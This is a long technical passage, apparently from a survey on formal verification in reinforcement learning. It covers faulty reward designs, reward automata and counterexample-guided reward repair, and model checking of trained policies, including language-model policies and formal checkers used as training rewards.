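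| Policy | Passes | Collides | Return with penalty c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.1c |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 − 0.05c |
| Timid | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the moderate and timid policies meet this limit, and the moderate one passes more often, so the designer should choose it. But the bold policy has the highest return for every penalty below 4, and the timid one for every penalty above 4. The moderate policy never has the highest return, so no penalty will select it. A model checker can compute each policy's collision probability and compare it with 0.05 directly.

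### Comparing runs when there is no model

Computing the best policy requires a complete model, which a developer may not have. A weaker test compares the returns of just two runs, which can be calculated by hand. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would prefer that the car stay parked. They could estimate both returns for nine published driving rewards, and seven of these gave the crash a higher return. Those seven have the same fault as the doorway reward, so the fault is evidently common.

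Knox and colleagues then asked how much risk each reward tolerates. For a run that crashes, one that stays idle and one that succeeds, they solved

G(idle) = q · G(success) + (1 − q) · G(crash)

for q, the probability of success at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying put. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- to 17-year-old in the United States. Even the most cautious would approve a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as that. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where ordinary road safety is the wrong standard.

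A reward can pass the first test and fail the second. Raise the doorway's collision penalty to 100, and waiting is better than pushing even when the door never opens. Now add a third action, squeezing past the closed door, which returns 9 if it succeeds and −100 if it ends in a collision. The robot is indifferent when

−50 = 9q − 100(1 − q), so q ≈ 0.46.

It would therefore accept a 54 per cent chance of a collision to avoid 50 steps of waiting. Limiting the acceptable risk to 1 per cent would require a penalty of almost 5,900.

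Knox and colleagues acknowledge the objection that such penalties may teach an agent that drives badly at first never to move. They suggest starting from a better policy, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Designers more often adjust the reward until the trained agent looks right. All eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had done this. The resulting weights may suit only the algorithm, training time and situations used in tuning.

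Language models can automate this trial and error. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, describes Eureka, a system in which a language model writes candidate rewards as code. Eureka trains a policy with each candidate, ranks the candidates by how well these policies do the task, and modifies the best one. Its rewards beat human-written ones on most tasks in a large benchmark. But the ranking depends on a separate measure of success, so faults that this measure leaves out don't lower a candidate's rank.

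Recorded runs can also reveal a reward that is too strict. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) trains language-model agents for tasks such as banking and travel, with formal rules that decide which actions comply with a policy. It recommends replaying the untrained agent's runs to check whether the rules block any action that the user asked for and the task requires. The replay found such errors in all three areas tested. They accounted for 26 of the 71 training runs that completed the task but broke a rule. Training still used the unchanged rules, which excluded these runs from the positive examples. A replay covers only situations that the untrained agent reached, so it can't rule out loopholes that a better agent would find.

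### Gu's reward automaton

Gu proposes checking the reward itself as a part of the model. The reward automaton, a kind of reward machine, runs alongside the car and keeps separate totals for safety (`sa`), progress (`pr`) and comfort (`co`). Safety has priority over progress, and progress over comfort. The automaton has four states:

| State | When the automaton enters it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
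| S1 | The car drives normally | All three totals rise at a rate of 1 |
| S2 | The car accelerates or turns too hard | Comfort falls |
| S3 | The car moves away from the goal | Progress falls |
| S4 | The car is too close to an obstacle | Safety falls, and the other two stay the same |

If the car is both too close to an obstacle and turning too hard, the automaton goes to S4, because safety takes priority. Progress and comfort can't rise in S4, so the car can't earn points for them while it is in danger.

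Four queries test the design before training. UPPAAL's exhaustive search can't use the continuous totals, so Qh refers to integer copies of them (`iSa`, `iCo` and `iPr`), as in the encoding of the car's position.

| Query | UPPAAL form | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Qe | `A[] !safe imply RA.S4` | Danger always leads to the safety penalty |
| Qf | `A[] !prog & safe imply RA.S3` | Moving away from the goal leads to the progress penalty, unless the car is in danger |
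| Qg | `A[] !comf & prog & safe imply RA.S2` | Rough driving leads to the comfort penalty, unless a more important one applies |
| Qh | `A[] RA.S4 imply w1·iSa + w2·iCo + w3·iPr <= 0` | Other rewards never outweigh an unsafe situation |

Qe, Qf and Qg can reveal a missing or misdirected transition, with a counterexample showing the drive on which it occurs, but not a wrong definition of `safe`, `prog` or `comf`. Gu defines comfort as acceleration and turning speed each below a fraction of their maximum. If braking is represented as negative acceleration, hard braking counts as comfortable. If left and right turns have opposite signs, a sharp turn in one direction also counts as comfortable. Qg would still hold, since it uses the same definition.

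Qh is the most important of the four because it compares the goals with one another. Suppose the car drives normally for ten time units and then comes too close to another vehicle. With all weights equal to 1, the total is 30 when the automaton enters S4, so Qh fails. Changing the weights to other positive values does not help, because all three totals have risen by the same amount. For Qh to hold, the automaton would need a further rule, such as a large deduction on entering S4 or a reset of the totals. Gu reports that the queries exposed faulty weights that let the accumulated reward for progress exceed the punishment for unsafe situations.

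A reward that satisfies Qh can still favour a collision. At the doorway, every run that ends in a collision has a return of −20 or less, so the corresponding requirement, "after a collision the total is at most 0", holds for every p. Yet with p = 0 the best policy collides, because waiting scores even lower. A reward can also violate Qh for a harmless reason. A bonus of 100 at the start of every episode could leave a positive total after a collision at the doorway, but it would not change which policy is best. Qh constrains only the sign of a total, while an agent's behaviour depends on how the totals of different policies compare, so a developer also needs to check the reward-optimal policy.

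### Dividing by 100

One rule in the automaton shows how useful simple arithmetic can be. When a collision occurs in S4, the automaton divides the safety total by a large number, such as 100:

| Safety total before the collision | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | −49.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −20 | −0.2 | +19.8 |

The rule penalizes a collision only if the total is positive. If the car drives normally for 10 time units and then stays too close to an obstacle for 30, its safety total is −20, and a collision raises it to −0.2. The car gains almost 20 points by hitting the obstacle. A second collision also lowers the total very little. If the first leaves it at 0.5, dividing by 100 again removes less than half a point.

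Gu attributes the design to Abouelazm and colleagues, but they recommend a separate penalty for collisions and a continuous term for risky driving, with no division. Subtracting a fixed amount would be closer to their recommendation and would always lower the total. A model checker could find the fault if the automaton stored the total from just before each collision and a query required the new total to be lower. The fault can't affect an agent that trains behind a correct shield, because the shield prevents collisions, and Gu notes that the rule is then unnecessary.

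### The driving experiment

Gu compared the automaton with a weighted sum in the intersection scenario from the environment checks. The automaton's reward was sa + pr + co. The weighted sum was

10 · safe + (5 + 100 · goal) · prog + comf,

in which each variable is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

| Reward | Shield | Learning time | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | no | 15.1 s | 20 |
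| Weighted sum | no | 310.8 s | 500 |
| Automaton | yes | 15.1 s | 20 |
| Weighted sum | yes | 16.0 s | 20 |

Without a shield, learning with the weighted sum took about 20 times as long as with the automaton. The time per episode was similar, at 0.6 to 0.8 seconds, so the difference comes from the number of episodes. With a shield, learning took almost equally long with both rewards. Including the 34.8 seconds needed to compute the shield, the weighted sum took 50.8 seconds with a shield, compared with 310.8 seconds without one. The shield did not save time with the automaton.

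The experiment covers one scenario, with one result per setting, and these figures measure speed rather than driving quality. Besides their structure, the two rewards differ in that the automaton's totals accumulate over the whole drive, while the terms of the sum describe only the current situation, and another sum might have done better.

Gu also chose the weights in the sum by observing the automaton and running the four queries, which took less than 20 seconds. Both designs in the comparison therefore used model checking. Gu expects that finding the weights without the automaton would have taken much longer, and the time saved would be a further advantage that the table doesn't measure.

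With the final weights, the sum can still favour an unsafe arrival where arriving safely takes longer or is impossible. Away from the goal, the weights preserve the order of priorities, because safety is worth 10 and the other two terms together at most 6. At the goal, however, progress is worth 105, so a car that arrives while too close to an obstacle can score 106, while a car that drives perfectly but has not arrived scores 16.

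### Rewards from verified models of motion

Part of a reward can also come from a safety proof. In *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Qian and Mitsch start from a model that combines a controller's decisions with differential equations for the vehicle's motion. They use theorem proving instead of model checking, so the proof covers all speeds and distances rather than a finite set of states. The ModelPlex tool then converts the model into a formula without differential equations, which a program can evaluate at every training step.

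Their example is a vehicle that approaches a lower speed limit. If v is its speed, d the new limit, A and B the maximum acceleration and braking, and ε the time between decisions, the vehicle has to start braking at a distance of

S = (v² − d²)/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε).

The first term is the braking distance. The second allows for one more period of acceleration before the brakes come on. With A = B = 3 m/s² and ε = 0.1 seconds, a vehicle that slows from 80 to 40 km/h needs about 66 metres. The formula permits other actions beyond this distance but requires full braking within it. The agent therefore receives a penalty for coasting at 60 metres, before it has broken any speed limit.

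To turn the formula into a number, Qian and Mitsch compute a robustness score, like that of STL, from the margins of its comparisons. At 60 metres, the results are:

- coasting: −3
- braking at 2 m/s²: −1
- full braking: about +6

The first two values are differences in acceleration and the third is a distance. The program compares them as if they had the same unit, and the proof doesn't determine how to weigh a metre against a metre per second squared. Qian and Mitsch therefore rescale the margins with functions that preserve their sign.

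The choice of function brings back some of the problems of hand-written weights. One of their examples cubes every negative margin to penalise violations more strongly. This turns −3 into −27 but −0.5 into −0.125, so it weakens the penalty for small violations. Another replaces a positive margin m with 1/m to encourage driving close to the limit. A margin of 0.01 then gives a reward of 100, while exceeding the limit by 0.01 incurs a penalty of only 0.01. An agent with slightly imprecise control could therefore gain reward overall even if it occasionally crossed the limit.

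Qian and Mitsch trained agents in a simulator where a car should drive as fast as the posted limits allow. The reward reached its final level after about 1,250 epochs with one version of the new safety term, compared with 3,000 for the original reward. But the agents used different learning rates and the rewards have different scales, so this is weak evidence of faster learning. Agents with the new term generally stayed further below the speed limit, though some still broke it when the next limit was lower, which is the situation the proof addresses. The proof guarantees that a controller is safe if it obeys the formula, but a reward only encourages an agent to obey it, so Qian and Mitsch suggest adding a shield.

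They also tested potential-based shaping, which, like Bacchiani's shaped reward, adds the change in a quantity Φ to the reward at every step. Here Φ measures safety. Without discounting, the best policy stays the same if Φ has the same value in all final states. Shaping that meets this condition can't spoil a good reward, but it can't repair a bad one either, so the robot at the faulty doorway would still push.

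In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch later proposed using such rewards so that a monitor overrules the trained controller less often. Separate verification then checks whether the neural network obeys the formula. Rewards for reaching a goal remain an open challenge. A proof that a vehicle can pass an intersection must contain either a finite plan or a function that measures progress, and Mitsch suggests using that function as a reward.

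### Correcting learned rewards with counterexamples

If a check shows that the reward favours unsafe behaviour, the counterexample can help correct the weights. At the faulty doorway with a collision penalty c, the run that pushes at once is a counterexample. The waiting run is better only if −c < −50. In general, each unsafe run gives an inequality that new weights should satisfy.

Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, applied this idea to rewards learned from demonstrations. Their program receives a list of features for each state, such as its distance from certain points, and looks for feature weights that give the demonstrated behaviour more reward than the alternatives. However, experts usually demonstrate only successes. In an 8-by-8 grid where one move in five was random, the expert's policy had a 24.6 per cent probability of entering an unsafe area within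 64 steps. Zhou and Li used 10,000 demonstrations, none of which entered the area. The learned reward gave the goal a high value but hardly distinguished the unsafe cells from their neighbours, and the best policy under that reward had an 82.6 per cent probability of entering them.

Their method adds a model checker to the learning process:

1. Compute the best policy for the current weights.
2. Use PRISM to check whether its probability of reaching an unsafe state is below the permitted limit.
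3. If it is too high, generate a counterexample, which is a set of unsafe runs whose combined probability exceeds the limit.
4. Choose new weights that favour the demonstrations and penalise the features of the unsafe runs.
5. Repeat, and put more emphasis on the unsafe runs for as long as the policy remains unsafe.

With a limit of 20 per cent, the resulting policy had a probability of 19.0 per cent, and with a limit of 5 per cent it had a probability of 4.2 per cent. If the user supplies a safe initial policy, the method always returns a policy that meets the limit. If it finds nothing better, it returns the initial policy, which may do nothing useful.

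Zhou and Li also tested cart-pole, in which a cart balances a pole for up to 200 steps:

| Policy | Probability of a violation | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from demonstrations only | 49.1% | 165 |
| Safest possible | 0.0% | 8 |
| Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |

The safest policy lets the pole fall. A limit of 10 per cent removed most of the risk and kept most of the performance, but the policy found with a limit of 5 per cent was far more cautious than necessary. In another task, a car has to climb a hill within 66 steps without speeding near the edges. With a limit of 20 per cent, the method found a policy that broke the speed rule with probability 4.9 per cent and never reached the top. Searching over weights can therefore miss useful policies between the extremes, as with the bold, moderate and timid policies.

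Each round also requires solving and checking the whole model. A round took about 3 seconds for a grid with 1,024 states and 57 seconds for one with 4,096. Zhou and Li built the cart and car models from sampled data. The violation probabilities for these two tasks therefore apply to the models, while the step counts come from the simulators.

*Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (2022), a student project, extended the method to several agents. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) learns a reward machine instead of a set of weights, so it can handle tasks such as patrolling rooms, where the right reward depends on what has already happened. In *Model, Data and Reward Repair*, Ghosh, Jha and colleagues treat correcting the reward as one of three ways to make a learned MDP meet a formal requirement, along with changing the model and changing the data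 it was learned from. The three are not interchangeable, because changing p from 0 to 0.1 in the doorway's model would make the reward pass its check, but the robot would still train in front of a door that never opens.

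## Finding faults in a trained policy

A well-designed reward determines which policy would be best, but the learning algorithm may settle on a worse one, so a developer also has to check the trained policy. Even a small network can have more than 100,000 weights, so inspecting them reveals little. A model checker can ignore the weights and use only the actions that the network selects.

### Building a Markov chain from the policy's choices

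Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool that connects trained policies to the model checker Storm. It needs a model of the environment in PRISM's language, the policy and a property, and it works as follows:

1. Start in the initial state.
2. Give the state to the policy and read off the action it chooses.
3. Add every state that this action can lead to, with the probabilities from the model.
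4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new state until there are none left.
5. Pass the resulting Markov chain to Storm.

The chain can be far smaller than the full MDP because it leaves out states that can be reached only through actions the policy doesn't choose. The intended doorway, where p is 0.1, has 151 states if each one records the number of steps taken. A robot that always waits can reach 101 of them, and a robot that pushes at once can reach only two. The number of layers and neurons in the network doesn't affect the chain's size, since COOL-MC evaluates the network once per reachable state.

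A policy that is safe from the initial state may still behave badly in states it doesn't reach from there. The result doesn't cover those states because the chain doesn't contain them.

The method requires discrete states and actions. It also assumes that the policy is memoryless, meaning that its choice of action depends only on the current state. At the doorway, a robot can wait 49 times and then push because the state includes the step count. If the state recorded only that the door was closed, COOL-MC would query the policy once and use the same action at every step. The chain would then describe a robot that always waits, even if the real one counted its steps and eventually pushed.

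Other tools analyse the network itself. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. A verifier can prove that the network never chooses "forward" for any sensor reading within a given error of the true one. This proof doesn't require a model of the environment and covers infinitely many inputs, but it covers only a single decision. Small errors can still add up to a collision over many steps, which only a check of whole runs would reveal.

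### Policies that randomise

Many learning algorithms, including PPO, produce policies that assign a probability to each action. The original COOL-MC handled these by following only the most probable action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* instead follows every action that has a probability above zero and weights each transition by the probability of its action.

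The difference can be large. Suppose the doorway robot waits with probability 0.99 and pushes with probability 0.01 at each step. Following the most probable action gives a collision probability of 0, but the true value is about 0.09. The published results include a more extreme case:

| Game and property | Most probable action only | All actions |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reach the other side | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
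| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |

The query for Crazy Climber has no time limit, so even a tiny chance of a fatal move at every step adds up to a probability of 1. The result therefore doesn't mean that the agent plays badly. A query with a time limit would show how soon collisions become likely.

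Following all actions also removes most of the savings. In all three games, the chain had as many states as the full MDP, because the policies gave positive probability to enough actions to make every state reachable.

### Platelet ordering

In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checks a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets expire after about five days, so the policy has to balance the risk of waste against the risk of shortages. The model, based on a regional blood bank in the Netherlands, counts platelets in units of four pools and allows at most 30 units in stock. A state contains the day of the week, the stock at each of five ages, the pending order, and whether the next event is an order or the day's demand. The policy can order up to 30 units on weekdays, as long as they fit, and none at weekends. Demand is random, and the penalty for a missing unit is five times the penalty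 for an expired one.

Gross used PPO to train a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons for 25,000 episodes. The full MDP has 1,684,220 states and about 20 million transitions. The chain for the stockout query has 5,209 states and 41,987 transitions, a reduction of more than 99.6 per cent. Each query covers 200 steps, or 100 days at two steps per day.

| Event within 200 steps | Trained policy | Lowest possible |
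|---|---|---|
| Stock is empty | 0.029 | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Stock is full | 0.0105 | 0 |
| Stock is empty without having been below 5 units before | 0.015 | not reported |

The trained policy is therefore far from the safest one. The two minimum values may belong to different policies, though, since a blood bank can avoid filling up by never ordering. The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward or the training is at fault, but checking the reward-optimal policy would. If its stockout probability were also about 3 per cent, more training would not help.

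From the last row, Gross concludes that about half of all stockouts follow a gradual decline that would give staff time to react. The query supports only the weaker conclusion that at least half come without warning. The true share without warning could be higher, because the query excludes every run in which the stock was ever below 5 units, even if that was weeks earlier and the stock had recovered.

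The results also cover less than the labels suggest. "Full" means that the stock has reached 30 units, but platelets can expire in a half-empty store. "Empty" misses many shortages, because in Gross's model the pending order arrives in the same step as demand uses up the stock. Suppose the bank has 8 units, 10 more are on the way and hospitals request 12. Four units of demand go unmet, but the next state contains 10 units, so "empty" is false. The probability of failing to meet demand at some point could therefore be well above 2.9 per cent.

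### Explaining the platelet policy

To find out what the policy relies on, Gross set one input of the network to zero at a time, rebuilt the chain and repeated the queries. Without the count of the freshest platelets, the stockout probability rose from 2.9 to about 33 per cent. Without the count of the second freshest, it rose to about 29 per cent. The count of the oldest platelets mattered most for avoiding a full stock. Removing the pending order did not change the probability of a stockout or of a full stock.

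Gross takes the last result to mean that the policy can infer what it needs from the stock. A simpler explanation is that the previous order has always arrived by the time the policy places the next one, so the pending order adds no information.

The large increase in stockouts is also ambiguous. Setting a count to zero gives the network an input with no fresh platelets, which should lead it to order more. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* describes a rule in COOL-MC that may explain the increase. If a policy chooses an unavailable action, the tool substitutes the available action that comes first alphabetically. If the same rule applied here, an order too large for the store would become an order of zero.

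Labelling each state with the chosen action lets a model checker search for particular orders. The policy never places orders of several sizes, and it would take about 400 million steps on average to first order 19 units. Gross replaced every order of 14 units, which the policy places in 11.8 per cent of reachable states, with an order of 6. The stockout probability fell only from 0.029 to 0.0287. Gross concludes that the policy places these orders when the stock is already sufficient. Another possibility is that the blood bank rarely enters those states, since 11.8 per cent is a share of states, not days.

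Gross has applied the same tool to other medical policies. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), one input was the most important in 93.4 per cent of states, and removing it reduced the probability of survival more than removing any other. Another case study, *COOL-MC* (2026), is about maintaining a network of bridges.

### From a violated property to a faulty decision

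When a policy exceeds a probability limit, the counterexample is a set of runs, as in Zhou and Li's method. For example, the doorway robot pushes with probability 0.01 at each step, and the limit on collisions might be 0.05. The most probable colliding run pushes immediately, with probability 0.01. The next waits once and then pushes, with probability 0.0089. The seven most probable colliding runs have a total probability above 0.05, and all of them end with a push at a closed door.

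Here the last action is clearly the mistake, but often the mistake comes earlier. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. If the car keeps its speed, it moves to position 5, and from there it will hit the obstacle even if it brakes. A developer who looked only at the final steps would blame the braking at position 5, although the car should have braked at position 3.

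Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, make this precise. A state is safe if some policy can avoid failure from there whatever happens, and a fault is an action that can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. To identify the safe states, set V to 1 in failure states and 0 elsewhere, and then repeat

V(s) ← minₐ max_{s′} V(s′)

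for every state that is not a failure, where s′ ranges over the possible outcomes of action a. States that still have the value 0 at the end are safe. At position 3 the car is safe and at position 5 it isn't, so keeping its speed at position 3 is the fault.

A developer can find faults by taking a run that ends in failure and deciding which of its states are safe. Schmalz and Jain show that TarjanSafe, an earlier algorithm for this, can take exponential time. Their algorithm takes polynomial time. It starts with an initial policy and changes it only where it turns out to be unsafe, and it was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the problems that suited TarjanSafe.

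The definition doesn't account for probabilities. If every action carries a one-in-a-billion risk of failure, no state is safe and no action counts as a fault. Rieder and colleagues instead compare the risk of each action with a threshold, as probabilistic shields do. They call a state "critical" if some actions exceed the threshold and others don't, and "dangerous" if all of them do. They use these categories to explain shields, but the categories also help diagnose a policy's faults. An action that exceeds the threshold is the policy's mistake in a critical state, but unavoidable in a dangerous one.

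### Testing the decisions that matter most

In many states the choice of action hardly affects safety, so a tester can save effort by concentrating on the others. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, rank each state by

rank(s) = max over actions a, a′ of [ e(s, a) − e(s, a′) ],

where e(s, a) is the highest probability of staying safe after action a. They query the policy in the highest-ranked states, remove the actions it didn't choose from the MDP, and recompute the best and worst safety probabilities for every state. If even the worst probability meets the requirement, they have verified the policy from that state, including any decisions they never queried. If the best one fails the requirement, so does the policy.

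In a grid with lava and slippery tiles, 33 queries were enough to classify all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. Choosing states at random required querying almost all of them. The agent had trained from a single starting state. A second agent, trained from random starting states, was safe wherever safety was possible, which suggests that the first failed in some states because it had not trained in them.

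Pranger and colleagues then tested drone policies in a model with 25,517 states and five levels of wind noise. From some states no policy can meet the safety requirement, so failures there can't be used to judge the drone's training. At the three lower noise levels, the policies had no other failures. At the two highest levels, they failed in 15 and 775 states from which safe behaviour was possible. Random testing also produced hundreds of failures at these levels, but it could not separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones.

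In a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, grouping similar states and testing 20 per cent of each group reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five. However, this method gives up the guarantee, because an untested state in a group may be unsafe.

### Estimating probabilities from simulated runs

When even the policy's own chain is too large to build, a developer can use statistical model checking to estimate the probability from simulated runs of the policy. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025) cites work by Timo Gros and colleagues that calls this "deep statistical model checking" when the policy is a neural network. To be within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to simulate

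n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 18,445 runs, however many states there are. The method also works for continuous states and for policies with memory, as long as a simulator is available.

Rare failures are the main difficulty. A thousand simulations of the platelet policy would contain about 29 stockouts. But showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure probability is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. Marzari and colleagues list rare events over long horizons among the field's open problems.

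Sampling can also help map where a network makes unsafe decisions. Marzari and colleagues compare methods for this on a small network for aircraft collision avoidance. An exact method took 6,352 seconds to find the whole unsafe region, while a method based on sampling covered 90.5 per cent of it in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 per cent. These maps cover single decisions, so they don't show how often the aircraft would enter the unsafe region.

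### Searching for failures with a checked abstraction

Falsification searches for failures without trying to prove that there are none. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) uses the model checker Storm to decide where to search. The method groups the states in a set of recorded runs into a small graph with readable descriptions, such as "near the start", and estimates the transition probabilities from the same data. A separate network estimates the risk in each group. Storm then checks whether the agent reaches its goal without entering a risky group.

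If Storm finds no violation, the program starts a search from the states with the highest estimated risk. At each step, an ensemble of networks estimates how much the state differs from the recorded data. If the state is too similar, the program alters it to increase the difference.

Le and colleagues tested the method on two navigation tasks and on insulin dosing for a simulated diabetes patient. They ran the search even where Storm had already found violations:

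| Method | Maze | Navigation2 | Insulin dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm on the abstraction | 5 to 11 | 5 to 11 | 5 to 11 |
| Guided search | 94 | 86 | fewer than DRLFuzz |
| DRLFuzz, a search guided by risk alone | fewer than guided search | fewer than guided search | 100 |

In insulin dosing, the guided search found violations that differed more from the recorded data and from each other. In the two navigation tasks, DRLFuzz found more varied violations.

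Some of the counted violations may not be real. The published algorithm records a violation when a state's estimated risk exceeds a threshold, even if no collision occurs. It also alters states during the search, and the agent may be unable to reach some of the altered states. Replaying each case from a normal starting state would show which violations are real.

Storm's results depend on the recorded runs in a similar way. Grouping states can create paths that no real run follows, as in the corridor with the pit, yet Le and colleagues consider a policy certainly unsafe if Storm finds a violation. The most common action in a group matched the agent's own action in 83 per cent of groups in Navigation2, 51 per cent in Maze and 37 per cent in insulin dosing. With k-means, a standard clustering method, the match was worse, and Storm found two violations in Navigation2 and none in the other tasks.

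When Storm finds no violations, that is also weak evidence that there are none. After Le and colleagues added a shield based on the risk estimates, Storm found no violations in either navigation task, but the guided search still found 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2.

They also prove that the whole method misses an existing violation with probability at most δ. The proof assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a group marked as high-risk. Recorded data can't guarantee this, because a failure may begin in an ordinary-looking state that the recordings don't cover.

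### Language models as policies

A language model can also act as a policy. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, translate each state into a prompt, such as a taxi's coordinates and remaining fuel, and convert the answer into an action. COOL-MC then builds the chain as usual. They tested five small open models on three tasks and compared them with agents trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the probability of failure, with the number of states in the chain in brackets:

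| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Frozen Lake agent falls into water | Stock trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

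Mistral's policy can't reach the goal on Frozen Lake, although it looks like the safest. Any route from the start to the goal passes through at least seven squares, and Mistral's chain has only four states. Its ten transitions are exactly those of an agent that always tries to move up and slides along the top edge forever. The agent trained by reinforcement learning falls in more often, but 0.18 is about the lowest risk for a policy that reaches the goal as often as possible. "Reach the goal without falling in" would have been a better property to check.

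The taxi results have a similar weakness. The only goal in the prompt was to avoid running out of fuel, and passengers weren't mentioned. Two of DeepSeek-R1's answers were also unusable, and the program can fall back on a default action in such cases.

Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always gave the same answer. The probabilities therefore apply to that seed, and a model that samples its answers normally could behave differently. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) deals with this randomness by building a Markov chain of text generation from a model's token probabilities, without an environment.

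### Policies written by language models

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* has a language model write a policy once instead of querying the language model in every state. The language model receives the PRISM code and the property, and writes out every weight of a small neural network. COOL-MC then checks the network against the property. If the network violates the property, the language model receives the result and edits the weights.

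The study used DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro on Frozen Lake, a stock market and a taxi-like transporter. In all 18 runs, the first network reached the highest probability any policy can achieve. The networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the largest MDP had 16,496 states. Storm can compute an optimal policy directly for MDPs of this size, so the experiment tests whether language models can write working weights but does not establish a practical need for them to do so.

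Checking was still useful, because other tests missed serious faults. Six networks written for two transport jobs all completed both with probability 1. When a third job was added, four still succeeded with probability 1, but the other two succeeded with probability 0. The check on two jobs could not reveal this, because these two networks failed only after finishing the second job.

In another test, the transporter had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although its accuracy, the share of states in which it chose an optimal action, was only 37.9 per cent. The language model then edited the weights to match a list of optimal actions. This raised the accuracy to 98.4 per cent but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. Accuracy counts every state equally, including states the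 policy never reaches, while a single wrong action on the route can make every run fail. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the probability returned to 1.

### Agents with memory and open-ended tools

These experiments show that a model checker can treat a language model like any other policy if the task is a small, known MDP and each answer depends only on the current state. Most language-model agents instead use a record of earlier steps to choose the next one, so the state would have to include that record. If each step can have ten different results, there are 10²⁰ possible records after 20 steps.

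Recurrent networks, which store their memory as a list of numbers, pose a related problem. Marzari and colleagues explain that a verifier has to consider every memory a real history could produce, but existing methods also include memories no real history could produce, which causes false alarms. Transformers, the networks behind language models, are even harder to verify because they process histories of varying length.

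Agents with open-ended tools don't meet the other requirement, a known environment. To check an agent that can run commands or search the web, a developer would have to list every possible result of every command or search, with its probability. Statistical checking only requires running the agent repeatedly in a test environment, but its results apply only to the kinds of tasks and tool results in the tests.

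## Formal checkers as a source of reward for language models

Gross and colleagues applied a model checker to trained language models, but a checker can also supply the reward during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to each task, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The program usually compares a final number with an answer key or runs tests on code. A model checker or program verifier can replace this program if the answer is a formal object, such as code, or if other software can convert the answer into one.

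### Ranking plans by the rules they satisfy

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, used a model checker to improve the driving instructions written by Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters:

1. Ask the model several times for the steps of a task, such as turning right at a traffic light.
2. Have it rewrite the steps with a fixed list of observations ("car from left") and actions ("turn right").
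3. Convert the steps into a finite automaton and combine it with a model of the intersection.
4. Use the model checker NuSMV to count how many of 15 traffic rules the combination satisfies.
5. In each pair of answers to the same task, prefer the one that satisfies more rules.

They trained on about 3,000 such pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely without computing a numerical reward. The share of rules satisfied rose from 60 to 90 per cent.

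The checker also found a fault that a person could easily miss. In one plan, the car looks left, checks for pedestrians, then turns right. In NuSMV's counterexample, the light turns red and another car arrives from the left during the check for pedestrians, and the first car turns without looking again.

Ranking plans by the number of rules they satisfy is crude, because a plan that breaks one vital rule ranks above a plan that breaks two minor ones. The five rules that Yang and colleagues discuss as examples, such as G(¬green → ¬go_straight), also hold for a car that stops and never moves again. A count of such rules can therefore never rank a useful plan above one that keeps the car stopped.

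### Partial credit for unfinished proofs

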